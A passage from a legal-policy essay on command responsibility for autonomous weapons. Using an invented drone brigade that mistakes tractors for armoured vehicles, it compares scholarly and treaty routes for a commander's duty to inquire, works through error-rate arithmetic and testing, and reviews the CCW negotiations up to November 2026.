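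That concession is awkward because the theory works best for a weapon that reports back and that the commander can stop, and worst for one like the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antenna. A commander could therefore reduce his legal risk by choosing the weapon that is hardest to control. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon in an environment where he has no control over it, but they say this when discussing what a commander should have known, and the prosecution must also prove effective control. A court could avoid this problem by assessing control at launch, when the commander could still have kept the drone on the ground.

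Punishment is another problem, because a commander cannot punish a weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias address this by reading the duty to "repress" crimes broadly. The Bemba trial judges defined the word to include restraining and holding back. A commander can restrain a weapon by sending it to a programmer to correct the defect, or by withdrawing it until the defect is corrected.

### Control over a tool

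Spadaro (2023) gives the most direct reply in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. She points out that commanders decide where, when and against what to use every weapon they have, and can withdraw any of them, yet nobody concludes from this that a howitzer is a subordinate. Several of the ten signs of control, such as the power to promote and discipline or a shared ideology, make sense only for people.

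Her textual argument is strong. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and the US military's law of war manual states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. Spadaro also argues that training a soldier differs from preparing a machine, because an instructor can assume that the soldier has common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter him if training fails. A study she cites found that staff at the Dutch defence ministry tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. That may help explain why the comparison with soldiers appeals to people, but it does not affect the weapon's legal status.

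She goes further and argues that a commander cannot have effective control over a weapon because it cannot be punished. The commander can neither discipline the weapon nor hand it to a prosecutor, and so lacks part of the ability that effective control involves. This argument is less convincing than the textual one. The International Criminal Court's definition joins the abilities to prevent, repress and refer crimes with "or", and a commander who can ground a drone can prevent its next attack.

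Spadaro's argument about the purpose of punishment is stronger. Some countries prosecute companies, which are not people either, but a fine or the loss of a licence affects managers and owners, who can change how the company behaves. She argues that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves none of the usual aims of punishment. That is a little too sweeping, because a deactivated drone cannot hit another tractor, but deactivation does not deter other drones or punish anyone for the harm.

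### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose a compromise in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, in which commanders would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" for the purposes of training and monitoring, but the duty to discipline would apply only to the people involved. Training means designing and testing the system to comply with IHL and updating it when errors appear. Monitoring means watching it in real time and being able to override or halt it. Scharf and Bazzy add that the commander's duty to seek out information includes questioning the software's recommendations.

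Scharf and Bazzy's case concerns software that recommends targets, not autonomous weapons. They discuss Lavender and Gospel, two systems the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, Lavender at first marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants and was wrong in up to 10 percent of cases. A person still had to approve each strike, however briefly. Scharf and Bazzy rely on this to argue that discipline should fall on people. Because such systems are not "making decisions autonomously", prosecutors can find a person to blame. That reason does not apply when a drone selects and attacks a target by itself. The advice about testing and monitoring applies to autonomous weapons much better than the claim that a guilty person will be found.

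They would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders, because these people influence what the system does. But that influence does not amount to effective control. A procurement officer who bought the invented brigade's drones, for example, cannot ground them or punish the operator. Buchan and Tsagourias, though bolder about the machine, are more cautious about which people count as commanders. They exclude manufacturers and developers, and accept that a programmer outside the chain of command could be a commander only in very exceptional circumstances.

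Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They draw on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply an attack on the village of Bogoro. But Katanga knowingly contributed to the crimes of a group of people with a common purpose. If the only other participant is a machine, there is no other person's crime for the accessory to assist.

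### The missing crime

The same difficulty affects command responsibility, and it would remain even if everyone agreed to call the drone a subordinate. In the invented brigade the argument runs as follows:

1. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. For future events, the International Criminal Court's general standard is virtual certainty that they will occur.
2. The operator meant to attack armoured vehicles and did not know that the software confused them with tractors. He committed no war crime.
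3. The drone has no state of mind for a court to judge, and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons.
4. Command responsibility is derivative, which means that it depends on a crime that a subordinate has committed or is about to commit.
5. No subordinate has committed one, so the commander is not liable as a superior, however bad the supervision was.

The commander is unlikely to be guilty as a perpetrator either. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that causing an unlawful attack does not make someone a perpetrator unless they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

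The operator is innocent because nobody told him about the tractors, and nobody told him because the commander never had anyone read the logs. Perversely, the commander cannot be punished for this neglect, because it left the operator without the knowledge that would have made his act a crime.

How often this happens depends partly on the mental state that the court requires. Suppose the operator does read the logs and learns about the nine tractors. The error rate is about 3 percent, so he is far from virtually certain that any single launch will hit a farmer. But the chance of at least one such mistake over the next 100 attacks is about 96 percent, if the rate stays the same and the mistakes are independent. A prosecutor would want the court to consider all the attacks together, but any army that fires thousands of shells knows that some will probably land on civilians, and that knowledge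 alone does not make its gunners war criminals.

Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, describes this operator better, because he knew of a particular defect and carried on. As Spadaro notes, the ICRC's commentary interprets "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I's list of grave breaches as including recklessness. A court applying that standard could find that the operator committed a crime, and the commander's liability could follow. The standard would not change the result for the operator who never learned of the tractors.

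Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether the weapon itself could have the required state of mind. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as being aware of an existing circumstance, or of a consequence that will follow if events take their ordinary course. They suggest that a weapon is aware of a circumstance when it senses or recognises it, and aware of a consequence when its code predicts that the target will be destroyed. Spadaro answers that the mental element exists to establish blame, and that only people can be blamed. On Buchan and Tsagourias's approach, a thermostat would be aware of the temperature, and it is hard to see how a criminal court could use that kind of awareness.

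They prefer a different solution, in which the wrongful act is enough. On this view, the attack on the civilian tractor counts as the underlying "crime" whatever anyone was thinking. They offer several reasons:

- A commander can be liable without knowing exactly who committed the crime, and a court cannot establish the state of mind of someone it has not identified.
- The duty to prevent begins before a crime is complete, when some of its elements are still missing.
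- If a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians and is not culpable, a commander who failed to stop him can still be liable.
- The commander's real wrong is neglect of his or her own duty.

The first point proves less than it seems to. If soldiers line up villagers and shoot them, a court can infer that the killers had the required intent without learning their names. The point about prevention shows that a commander must act early, but not that a court can convict when no crime ever takes place.

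The impaired soldier is a better example. Spadaro accepts that some scholars would hold the commander liable for failing to prevent such a killing, but replies that excuses of this kind are exceptional, while a machine never has a guilty mind. A drone that takes a tractor for an armoured vehicle is also less like a mentally ill soldier than like one who makes an honest mistake of fact, and that soldier commits no crime. If the wrongful act alone were enough, commanders would also be responsible for their soldiers' honest mistakes, unless the law had a special rule for machines. Buchan and Tsagourias defend neither that result nor a special rule.

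Their last reason, about neglect of duty, depends on the Yugoslav tribunal's view that a commander is guilty of his own failure to act. But in the passage they quote, the tribunal said the commander bears this responsibility "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates". It was describing what the commander is blamed for, and it still required that subordinates had committed crimes. Spadaro therefore describes the current law better. She also opposes changing it, because a commander could then be liable for negligence whenever a weapon under his or her supposed control went wrong.

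### Whether human mistakes are any different

The absence of a crime is alarming only if it is unique to machines. Heller, a law professor who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that it is not. He describes cases in which soldiers kill civilians and nobody is guilty. A bombardier aims at a military base, and the wind carries some of the bombs into a civilian area. A soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, and dozens of civilians arrive while it is in flight. Another soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance that he mistakes for a tank. He is not guilty of a war crime as long as his belief was honest, even if it was grossly negligent.

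Heller concludes that the gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such unpunishable mistakes more often than soldiers do. He also thinks critics exaggerate how often nobody will be guilty. In one of his examples, a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it had no idea that it could make this mistake, but the programmer had tested the software and knew. The programmer could then be guilty of aiding and abetting, on Heller's view. (Who committed the crime that the programmer aided is not obvious, which is the missing-crime problem again.)

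Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller. She agrees that human decision-making is limited and that the accountability gap already exists, but refuses to accept it as inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between human errors and machine errors. Armies are mostly combining people and AI systems, so programmers, the workers who label training data, intelligence staff and operators all help to produce an attack, and an error may pass through several of them. She thinks the law should deal with the errors of the whole "socio-technical system".

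She also doubts that the machines are as accurate as their supporters expect. States have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be. Judging its accuracy requires knowing both how often it recognises its intended targets and how often it correctly leaves other things alone. A drone could find every armoured vehicle in a district and still be dangerous because it also attacks tractors.

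Bo's objection weakens the comparison more than it weakens Heller's legal point. If nobody in a team of people and machines acted with intent or recklessness, the team's mistake is not a war crime. But her account gives a commander more possible causes to investigate. The tractor attacks might come from the training images, from a target profile that somebody made too broad, or from an operator who sent the drones over farmland at harvest time. A commander who asked only whether the drone or the human had erred could miss all of these.

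Neither writer gives a commander a reason to look less closely. Heller argues against a ban, and his own test requires someone to find out how often weapons make mistakes. He adds that an operator who kept using a weapon he knew had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. His comparison also leaves out the effect of shared software. When a soldier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, only that soldier has made the mistake, but if the invented brigade's 100 drones run the same software, they probably all share any flaw found in one.

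### Supervising the people who use it

Commanders remain responsible for supervising human subordinates, whatever the drone's legal status. Heller writes that ordinary command responsibility applies to the commanders of people who operate machines. Spadaro agrees and sets out what this involves. The commander should make sure that operators understand how the weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to deactivate it. The commander must also understand the weapon well enough to judge whether operators are using it lawfully, and can issue orders on where and for how long they may use it. Spadaro also considers reports on earlier attacks essential, so that the commander can require reprogramming if necessary.

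In the brigade, the commander has to find out what the operator did and knew. The commander can judge whether it was reasonable for the operator to keep launching only by learning what the drones had been hitting. So although the duty formally concerns a person, it also requires the commander to check the drones' logs.

The commander owes this duty under IHL, as part of the state's obligations to the other treaty parties, and in practice answers for it to his or her own superiors. Poor supervision can lead to discipline, but the commander can be criminally convicted for it only if the operator or another subordinate commits a crime. Spadaro adds that after one malfunction both the operator and the commander are on notice about future uses, so the operator may not be innocent if the weapon malfunctions again.

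### Constant care and precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies even when there is no subordinate and no crime. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack if they can expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

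Spadaro argues that constant care requires soldiers and commanders to understand how their weapons work, although IHL does not say so expressly. That requirement seems to extend to knowing how the weapons have been performing. Before the brigade sends a tenth drone over the farming district, a planner has to decide whether the weapon is suitable and how much harm to expect. The records of the nine attacks on tractors are probably the best evidence available. A planner who doesn't read them lacks the information needed to make those decisions. The same would be true if the weapon were a howitzer that kept dropping shells on the same village.

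Article 57 is therefore the firmest basis for a duty to inquire if the weapon is only a tool. It does not mention logs or specify how many records a staff must read, and the meaning of "feasible" is open to dispute. States have also made a looser political commitment that commanders will use "appropriate care" with military AI. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as requiring conscious decisions informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and its surroundings, and IHL. The commitment is not a treaty obligation, but this interpretation of it also supports a duty to inquire.

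The duty falls on the people who plan and decide, so it can apply to a staff officer as well as to the brigade commander. It protects civilians, but they usually cannot enforce it. According to Spadaro, failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime, but it can make the state responsible. The state may then have to compensate for the harm. Dickinson (2018) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and that they are often reluctant to do so. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, although many of its provisions have arguably become customary law.

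### Answering to the armed forces

Kraska's *Command Accountability for AI Weapons Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that there is no accountability gap. Its argument rests on how armed forces work, with commanders always directly accountable for the weapons they use, including AI weapons. Spadaro describes Kraska's concept of accountability as covering administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. Commanders answer to senior officers and civilian leaders, whose responses can range from ending a commander's career to prosecution under military law.

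This is a good description of command, and it gives commanders a practical reason to inquire, because an officer who has to explain nine burnt tractors to a general must first find out about them. But it leaves the gap that worries criminal lawyers, since a commander can be accountable for a weapon without being guilty of a crime when it fails. Kraska's approach also depends on a superior who wants an explanation. If the general is pleased with the drones' results and doesn't ask about the tractors, the commander may never have to explain them.

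Dickinson uses the term "administrative accountability" for the inquiries, penalties and reforms that an army or a government can use without a criminal trial. Borrowing from the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw, she asks who must answer, to whom, for what, by what process, by what standard and with what effect. An officer or an entire organisation may have to answer to a superior, the public or the victims, and the effect may be a reprimand or a new procedure.

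Her main example is an American gunship's attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which did not involve autonomous weapons. The attack killed 24 patients, 14 staff members and four caretakers. An army investigation found a series of human and technical errors. The aircraft had taken off early, without the list of protected sites, and its video link had failed. Officers who had the list approved the coordinates without realising they were the hospital's. The investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the law of war but had not committed war crimes, a finding that human rights organisations disputed. Sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command, and the defense secretary ordered reviews of training and the rules of engagement.

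Bo's point about linked errors applies well to the Kunduz inquiry, which could examine the whole chain because it did not need to find one person with criminal intent. Inquiries can also go beyond breaches of IHL. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case, the system misidentified a British plane as a missile and the operator accepted the identification. In the other, the operators put the battery in a ready state without realising that it would fire automatically at a false target. A task force of mostly civilian experts later studied the system's failures and recommended changes.

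Dickinson finds a legal basis for such inquiries in Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, because the commander's duties under that article cover "breaches of the Conventions and of this Protocol", not only war crimes, and the article mentions disciplinary as well as penal action. US Defense Department policy required the military to report and investigate any possible violation of the law of war backed by credible information, partly so that senior commanders would know what was happening in their areas of operations. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have comparable inquiries.

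Requiring "credible information" is a weakness, however, because an investigation may never start if nobody reads the brigade's logs and no villager complains. Administrative procedures work best after somebody has noticed the harm, so they need a commander who is already looking. Dickinson acknowledges that officers have wide discretion over whether to investigate and what penalty to impose, that they may not be independent, and that the public often cannot see what they did. The military law expert Eugene Fidell criticised the Kunduz investigation for taking place behind closed doors.

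The routes compare as follows. A route "survives" if it can still support a duty to inquire when the law treats the weapon only as a tool.

| Route | Who owes the duty | To whom | What follows from breach | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon as subordinate (Buchan and Tsagourias) | The commander with effective control over the weapon | The state's treaty partners; a criminal court judges the breach | Criminal liability for the commander | No |
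| Digital subordinates (Scharf and Bazzy) | Commanders, and in their view developers and procurement officers | As above | Criminal liability and discipline for the people involved | Only as good practice in testing and monitoring, unless another rule requires it |
| Supervision of human operators (Spadaro, Heller) | The operators' commander | The state's treaty partners, and in practice the commander's superiors | Discipline; criminal liability only if a subordinate commits a crime | Yes |
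| Constant care and precautions (Article 57) | The state, through those who conduct operations and plan or decide on attacks | The state's treaty partners, for the protection of civilians | State responsibility; no international crime for failing to take precautions alone | Yes |
| Military accountability (Kraska) | The commander | Senior officers and civilian leaders | Political, professional or legal sanctions | Yes |
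| Administrative accountability (Dickinson) | Individuals, units or whole organisations | Superiors, government, the public and sometimes victims | Reprimand, loss of rank or command, retraining, institutional reform | Yes, but somebody usually has to notice the harm first |

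## Before deployment: learning how the system behaves and setting its limits

Judging whether nine burnt tractors in 280 attacks is too many requires knowing how many mistakes to expect. Before the first launch, the invented brigade's commander therefore has to learn how the drone behaves, and then write down where it may operate and which events will count as warning signs.

### What a legal review leaves open

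Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state's lawyers normally do this long before a brigade receives the weapon. They ask whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military target, and whether its use needs legal restrictions. To answer these questions, they need test results on its accuracy, reliability and foreseeable effects, as Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, explains in *Command Responsibility: A Model for Defining Meaningful Human Control*.

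A weapon can pass this review and still be unsuitable for a particular farming district. According to Miller, a high rate of false alarms makes a weapon inherently indiscriminate only if there are no battlefield conditions in which commanders could direct it at a military target. A lower rate restricts the circumstances in which they may use it. So a certificate that the drone is lawful is of little use to the brigade commander without the conditions attached to it and the test reports behind it.

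It is also unclear what the reviewers have to examine. In September 2026 a group of government experts meeting at the UN in Geneva described a lethal autonomous weapon system as including "technological components operating together" with a weapon. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this description could cover sensors and analysis software that are not weapons themselves, and that states might then have to review those too. If the brigade's drones took their first hint of a target from another unit's cameras, a test of the drones alone would miss any mistakes that began with the cameras.

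Software updates create a similar difficulty because they can change the drone's behaviour overnight. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, calls for a new review of modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, which would presumably exclude a change to the battery software. Retraining the recognition software should count, even when the manufacturer describes it as an improvement, because software that has become better at recognising tractors may have become worse at recognising buses. The commander needs to know which software version the testers used and which is on the drones.

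### The baseline error rate

The baseline error rate is the share of attacks that a commander should expect to be mistaken, based on testing and earlier use. People easily confuse it with the false-positive rate, the share of civilian objects that the software wrongly labels as military. Test reports often give the false-positive rate, but the commander needs the baseline error rate, and the two can differ greatly.

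Suppose the invented drone recognises 95 percent of armoured vehicles and mislabels 1 percent of tractors, and that it attacks everything it labels as armoured. The outcome depends on what is in the area:

| Area | Armoured vehicles attacked | Tractors attacked | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line: 100 armoured vehicles, 100 tractors | 95 | 1 | about 1 percent |
| Farmland at harvest: 20 armoured vehicles, 2,000 tractors | 19 | 20 | about 51 percent |

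The software is equally good in both places. An officer who relied on the test report's 1 percent when sending the drones over the farmland would be wrong by a factor of about 50. Miller suggests that a commander may need only minimal controls if a weapon's false-positive rate is significantly lower than a human's. That is reasonable if the two rates were measured in surroundings similar to those where the weapon will be used. A weapon that made fewer false identifications than soldiers on a test range full of tanks could still do terrible damage in an area full of tractors.

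The size of the test also matters. If testers ran 500 attacks in surroundings like the front line and five were mistaken, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. At 20 attacks a day, that means between about one mistake a fortnight and nearly one every two days. A manufacturer that reports no mistakes in 100 test attacks has shown even less, because a weapon with a true error rate of 3 percent would still make no mistakes in such a test about one time in 20.

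These calculations assume that the test attacks were independent. If the testers used the same three tractors 500 times, they learned little about how the system responds to other tractors. The commander should therefore ask what objects, weather and seasons the tests included, and whether anybody tried to fool the software. US policy, as Miller quotes it, requires testing in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That standard is sensible because an enemy will soon start disguising its tanks.

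### Failure modes and the people who use the weapon

An average error rate doesn't show the conditions in which mistakes cluster, so a useful test report lists the weapon's failure modes, the specific ways it is known to go wrong. A drone might confuse vehicles seen from directly above, for example, or lose its position when the enemy jams satellite navigation. A commander can plan around a failure mode, such as by keeping the drone on the ground in fog, but can use an error rate alone only to decide whether to use the weapon.

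Commanders should consider separately what happens if a weapon loses its radio link. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control of autonomous weapons by the German parliament's research service, treats weapons without a continuous data link as a special case, along with swarms. Miller proposes that commanders decide beforehand what a supervised weapon will do if jamming cuts it off. He would let the weapon continue if the mission would be lawful without supervision, and otherwise require it to stop attacking. If the weapon can't be programmed to do this, he proposes that the commander plan as though it were fully autonomous from the start.

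The commander also has to find out whether the operators trained on the version they are using, and whether they know its failure modes and how to stop it. The Patriot crew in Iraq misunderstood their battery's ready state, which no test of the missile's accuracy would have revealed. The December 2025 draft recommends guidance and training for operators and for everyone in the "responsible chain of command", which includes the commander. It also recommends that states reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

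### Miller's definition of human control

Diplomats have argued for years about "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The United States objected that the phrase is ambiguous, and preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Miller tries to give the phrase a usable meaning by asking what control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders do not control every pull of a soldier's trigger. They plan the operation and set its limits, and they answer for how their forces behave. He concludes that designers must build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can:

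1. understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
2. limit, at a minimum, when and where it operates;
3. effectively investigate why it did something unexpected.

He illustrates the second requirement with an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and has a slightly higher false-positive rate than a human. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns and to hours with little civilian traffic, and could put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. She could send her helicopters to the towns, because their human pilots are better than the weapon at telling fighters from civilians. If she wants to use the weapon closer to a town, she might need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as places where it may not fire. In the town itself, even that may not be enough, and a person would have to supervise the weapon or approve its targets.

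This is a good account of how operating limits should work, because the limits tighten as the danger to civilians grows. They also help compensate for the weapon's weakness at verifying that a particular object is a military target. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. The fact that rocket launchers are military does not show that the object a sensor has found is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van", in the article's words. Writing "armoured vehicles only" on an order therefore does not verify any target, but keeping the drone in areas with few tractors at least makes it more likely that an object it identifies as an armoured vehicle is one.

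Miller's third requirement is harder to meet. He acknowledges that it was difficult, if not impossible, to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did, and he thinks "understandable AI" will be essential. Without it, he expects that commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Miller seems to ask for more than the commander needs. If the drones keep hitting tractors in one district, the commander can keep them out of that district without knowing what happened inside the software. An explanation is needed to repair the fault and send the drones back.

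Miller also argues that a weapon's unintended action can be unforeseeable only the first time. Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the US Army, told him that if an accident keeps happening and nobody prevents it, the commander "will have a difficult time arguing that the problem is unforeseeable". But someone has to decide what counts as the same accident. If a drone hits a tractor in July and a combine harvester in August, it may have failed in the same way both times or in different ways, and a commander under pressure to keep flying will be tempted to treat the failures as unrelated. This is a strong reason to define the warning signs before deployment, when nobody yet has an interest in explaining away a particular strike.

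(Miller says that a commander who fails to investigate could be criminally liable. That is true only if a subordinate commits a crime, for the reasons that Spadaro gives.)

### Deciding in advance, and deciding again

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) models these decisions on medicine's advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. Devitt proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon while they still have time to think and can consult experts.

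The directive would follow long planning. The people who will authorise the weapon would work with it in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that humans would answer for its use. Devitt would slow down the simulation of a cyber weapon that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could work through each decision, and speed up that of an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks. Testers would put a swarm through many situations and show people the range of results. The directive would then authorise certain future actions, and lawyers could examine it after an incident to see who had agreed to what.

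The proposal suits the brigade's problem well, since nobody there can think carefully about 10,000 classifications as they happen. But it explains how to write a directive without providing a model one. Devitt leaves the legal requirements and operational limits for each weapon to others, and accepts that it is an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough.

The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, but the farmer on the tractor has not agreed to any risk. A care directive also takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, whereas the brigade commander can still decide the next morning, with 20 more attacks to learn from, and still has a duty to supervise.

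Peter Margulies, an American law professor, places more weight on this continuing duty. His standard of "dynamic diligence", set out in a 2017 book chapter on command responsibility for computer-guided weapons, would require commanders to keep assessing the weapon's performance in use and to adjust its operating limits, and the way people work with it, as they learned more. That suits software that changes and an enemy who adapts. Its weakness is that "dynamic" does not specify how often commanders should make these assessments. For the brigade, revising the limits weekly seems feasible, because each revision would draw on only 140 attacks. An army with a hundred such brigades would need to share results between them, or each would have to discover the tractor problem for itself.

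### Whether commanders know enough

A brigade commander is usually not a software engineer, but an officer can understand a statement like "this version mislabels one tractor in a hundred" without knowing how a neural network works. The usual reply to the objection that commanders cannot judge such systems is that artillery commanders do not design shells either. They need to know how far shells tend to land from the target, and someone else can work out why. Meier likewise told Miller that a commander should first consider what the weapon was designed to do and what tests have shown it can "reliably and consistently do".

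The comparison with shells is limited because engineers understand why a shell drifts in the wind and can predict what it will do in a wind they have not tested. They often can't make such predictions about recognition software. They know how it performed on the examples they tried, but a new kind of tractor may produce a result that surprises them as much as the commander. Experts are more likely to admit this uncertainty, but more expertise will not remove it.

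A technical adviser on the brigade's staff could still help a great deal. The adviser can:

- turn a false-positive rate into an expected number of mistakes for a particular district;
- check that the drones carry the version that the testers used;
- notice that nobody tested the drone in snow;
- tell the commander which strange results deserve attention.

The adviser cannot decide how many burnt tractors would be acceptable when destroying a tank column. That is a judgement about proportionality, and the law leaves it to the people who plan and decide on the attack. An engineer may also not know that the harvest starts on Monday, but an intelligence officer or a local mayor could tell the staff.

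Access may be a bigger obstacle than skill. An adviser needs the test data, and perhaps the training images, but these often belong to the manufacturer. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated on the day the expert group adopted its report that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A manufacturer could send its own adviser, who would know the product well but have a reason to play down its faults.

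Miller expects much of the expertise to be held at higher levels of command. He thinks that a national command will probably have to run a large training programme before commanders may use these weapons in combat, and that a headquarters with specialists will carry out investigations. If headquarters gave the brigade a misleading figure, the senior commander may face discipline. But the figure does not excuse the brigade commander if the facts show that he or she should have known better. The Tokyo tribunal took a similar view of officials who accepted assurances about prisoners despite frequent reports of crimes. Once there are pictures of nine burnt tractors, a commander has little reason to rely on an adviser's assurance that the software is 99 percent accurate.

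### What national rules and political commitments require

The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central requirement, in the 2012 text that Miller quotes, is that a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. Tests must show that the weapon functions as expected and is robust enough to minimise failures that could cause unintended attacks. Senior leaders must make sure that training and information allow people to use it "with appropriate care". If a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, loses its radio link, it must not go on to choose new targets by itself.

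The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. Its scope clause, as reproduced in a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), covers "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment". The directive therefore formally covers a weapon's use, but most of the requirements above concern getting it ready. What happens after a bad strike depends largely on the separate American reporting policy, which requires credible information.

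The commitment to "appropriate care" with military AI comes from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is more explicit about what comes after deployment than the directive's central requirement is. States that endorse it should test military AI throughout its life and monitor self-learning systems to make sure their safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

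British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This principle does not specify how much commanders should find out. Australia has told the UN expert group that it uses a "system of control", with layers that begin with design and legal review and continue through training and the orders for each operation. This is closer to what the brigade needs because it does not rely on any one check to catch everything.

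### The Geneva negotiations

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Its December 2025 draft is the closest thing yet to an international checklist for operating limits. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should also test weapons with realistic simulations, prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

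Nearly all of this uses the word "should". The wording is firmer on what follows an incident, where states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and appropriate action. But that duty applies to incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and somebody has to notice an incident first, so a state could comply with the investigation clause even if its brigades never read their logs. The draft does not expressly require comparing a weapon's mistakes in use with those in testing, although it does apply its measures on testing and training "as applicable" to the weapon's whole life.

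The draft text grew stricter in some places and looser in others. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft required testing in realistic and variable environments, adequate predictability and reliability, and traceability, which would help in reconstructing an attack. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the danger of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then return. The bus may have been a lawful target when the commander set the limits but a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes.

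The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair called the result "monumental" a few days later, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

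The wording on legal reviews seems to have become stronger. The December draft said that states "should" conduct them, but hours before the adoption, Türkiye named the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". Türkiye said that it understood such wording only to reflect obligations that each state already had. Its own obligations do not include Article 36, since it has not joined Additional Protocol I. If other states read the report in the same way, the change to "must" will have very little effect.

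On 21 November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because military powers including the United States and Russia opposed the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. In early December the ICRC renewed its call for a ban on weapons that target people in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

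For a commander in the field, the conference changed nothing. Existing law and national orders still apply, and they cover the period before launch in more detail than the period after it:

| Rule | Status | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I | Legal review of a new weapon | No express duty to monitor performance |
| Articles 57 and 87 | Binding on the same states | Feasible precautions in planning an attack | Constant care, and suppressing and reporting breaches |
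| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the US military | Design, testing and training | Covers employment, but its main requirements are about preparation |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | Testing for well-defined uses | Monitoring of self-learning systems, and the ability to switch a system off |
| UN expert group's draft of December 2025 | Not binding, and later drafts replaced it | Operating limits, testing, training and legal review | Review of significant modifications and investigation of incidents |

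### One page for one type of drone

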